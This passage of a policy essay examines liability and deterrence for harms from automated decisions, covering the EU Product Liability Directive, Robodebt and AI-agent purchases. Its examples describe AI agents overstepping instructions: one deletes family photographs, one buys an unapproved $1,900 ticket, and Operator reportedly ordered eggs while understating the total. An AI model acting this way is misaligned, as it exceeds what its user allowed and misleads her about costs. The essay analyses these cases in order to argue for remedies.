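Parents did not have to prove their losses to get the flat payment, which was sensible given that the authority had demanded impossible paperwork. The payment was far more generous than the Australian average. But €30,000 is too much for someone who lost €500 and too little for someone who lost a house. Such a large sum also attracts many applicants, and staff assessing new applications cannot at the same time assess the further losses of known victims. The Australian government had an easier task, since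 it could find its errors by looking for one calculation. The Dutch authority had to reconstruct individual files, some of which it had first given to parents with most of the text blacked out.

### Liability without an explanation

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant was careless. If a model caused the injury, that can mean finding out how developers built and tested it. Under strict liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

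The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy up her computer, and it erases her family photographs. A specialist charges €900 to recover them. Her claim against the company that made the agent could go like this:

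1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the empty folder and her instruction.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the execution log and test results, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or that the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
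4. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
5. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, for example with a log showing that she had told the agent to delete that folder. But if nobody can work out why the agent erased the photographs, her claim no longer automatically fails. This seems right, since the company chose to sell a system it could not explain and only the company can improve it.

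One defence that might matter a great deal for AI is that scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have known, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. Countries may remove this defence, but where it remains, companies will probably argue that nobody could have predicted what their model did. Courts should be sceptical of that argument when the general kind of failure, such as deleting the wrong files, is well known.

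The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes damage to the product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. This leaves out most of the cases that matter for automated decisions, including financial losses such as a refused loan, a driver's lost income or an unwanted order of eggs. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other kinds of claims, including some discrimination claims, but abandoned it in 2025.

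In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would help a company if someone else's AI agent broke into its network. It may not help the agent's own user, who is unlikely to count as a third party. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

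### When carelessness pays

A company that cares only about money will take care if

*p* × *F* > *s*

where *p* is the chance that it will be held liable for carelessness, *F* is what it would then have to pay, and *s* is what it saves by being careless. Economists have used versions of this condition since the 1960s to analyse crime. Strictly speaking, *p* should be the amount by which carelessness raises the chance of liability. If courts punished careful and careless companies equally often, nobody would have a financial reason to be careful.

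Suppose a lender could prevent 400 wrongful refusals a year by checking its data supplier's records, at a cost of €300,000. Each wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,500, so the checks would prevent €600,000 of harm and are worthwhile overall. But most people never challenge a refusal. If 3% of the 400 applicants obtain compensation, the lender pays 12 × €1,500 = €18,000, so it saves €282,000 by not checking the records.

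If a regulator also has a 10% chance of catching and fining the lender for that year's carelessness, the fine must exceed €282,000 / 0.10 = €2.82 million. If 40% of fines fail on appeal, the chance that the lender pays falls to 6%, and the fine must exceed €4.7 million. If the lender pays eight years later and could earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime, the figure rises to about €8.7 million, which is 29 times the cost of the checks and more than 14 times the harm they would have prevented.

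The delay in this example is realistic, since the AP fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that began in 2018. Appeals also matter, since close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land. Many of the challenges will fail, so the share that companies avoid paying is probably lower. PPC Land also reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Most of those cases were presumably minor, but a company could reasonably conclude that the chance of a fine was small.

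Raising the penalty has a limit, because a small lender might go bankrupt before paying €8.7 million. Regulators can also make liability more likely. If random audits raised the chance of a fine that survives appeal from 6% to 30%, the fine in the example could be a fifth as large. A collective claim on behalf of all 400 applicants would cost the lender €600,000, enough to make the checks financially worthwhile even without a fine.

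The condition also assumes that whoever decides to be careless will bear the cost, which is often false in government. Robodebt began as a budget measure, and SBS News puts its cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is probably money the government was never owed, because the A$1.73 billion in false debts and the two settlements add up to almost the same amount. But taxpayers are still paying for the settlements, which come to about A$660 million. A likely and prompt finding of misconduct would probably deter officials more than a larger bill for the treasury. In Robodebt, the findings came years later, after most of the people concerned had left.

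### When a user's own AI agent causes the loss

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a refundable flight for less than $600, and it buys a non-refundable one for $1,900. She could ask the airline for a refund, but it sold a valid ticket through her account. Her bank may treat the payment as authorised, as Kiplinger found banks do. She would then have to seek the money from the company that provides the agent.

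The contract will probably limit what she can recover. The American terms of use that OpenAI published in December 2024, which applied when Operator bought the eggs, offered the service "as is". They capped the company's liability at the greater of US$100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240 of her $1,900, and only if she established that OpenAI was liable. Most disputes had to go to arbitration or a small claims court, and users gave up the right to bring class actions.

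European users are somewhat better off. Someone who buys goods online from a business can usually return them within 14 days without giving a reason, so it does not matter why the agent ordered them. This would work for the unwanted shirt, but the rule excludes flights and food that spoils quickly, such as eggs. Companies cannot use their contracts to avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive, but that only helps users whose agent damages something the directive covers. As a result, a user could claim €900 for erased photographs but nothing for a €1,900 ticket.

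The user can report a fault in the system, but only the provider can fix it. Rules specific to AI agents are also scarce. Raji and Bashir found only one governance framework written for them, which Singapore released in January 2026. It is guidance for organisations and gives users no right to a refund.

The provider's incentive is weak for the same reason as the lender's. Suppose an agent makes unapproved purchases that cost 100,000 users $30 each, $3 million in total. If 1% of them get their money back from the provider, it pays $30,000, which is too little to justify a $500,000 repair. Bad publicity may matter more. OpenAI responded when a newspaper columnist asked about the eggs, but most users can't publicize their complaints that widely.

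A provider could promise to refund any purchase that an agent makes without a required approval. The execution log would show whether the user had approved it, so neither side would need to know what went on inside the model. Users would get their money back quickly, and the provider would pay for its own failures. With the same invented figures, if half of the affected users claimed, the provider would owe $1.5 million and the repair would be worth making. The provider might worry that users who change their minds would deny approving a purchase, but the log would guard against this as long as neither side could alter it.

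Such a promise would not cover a user who approved a purchase because the agent misled her. Operator, for example, understated the total for the eggs. If it had asked the columnist to approve that total, the log would have contained a valid approval for the wrong price. The refund should therefore also apply whenever the charge exceeds the amount the user approved, which a program can check by comparing the two.
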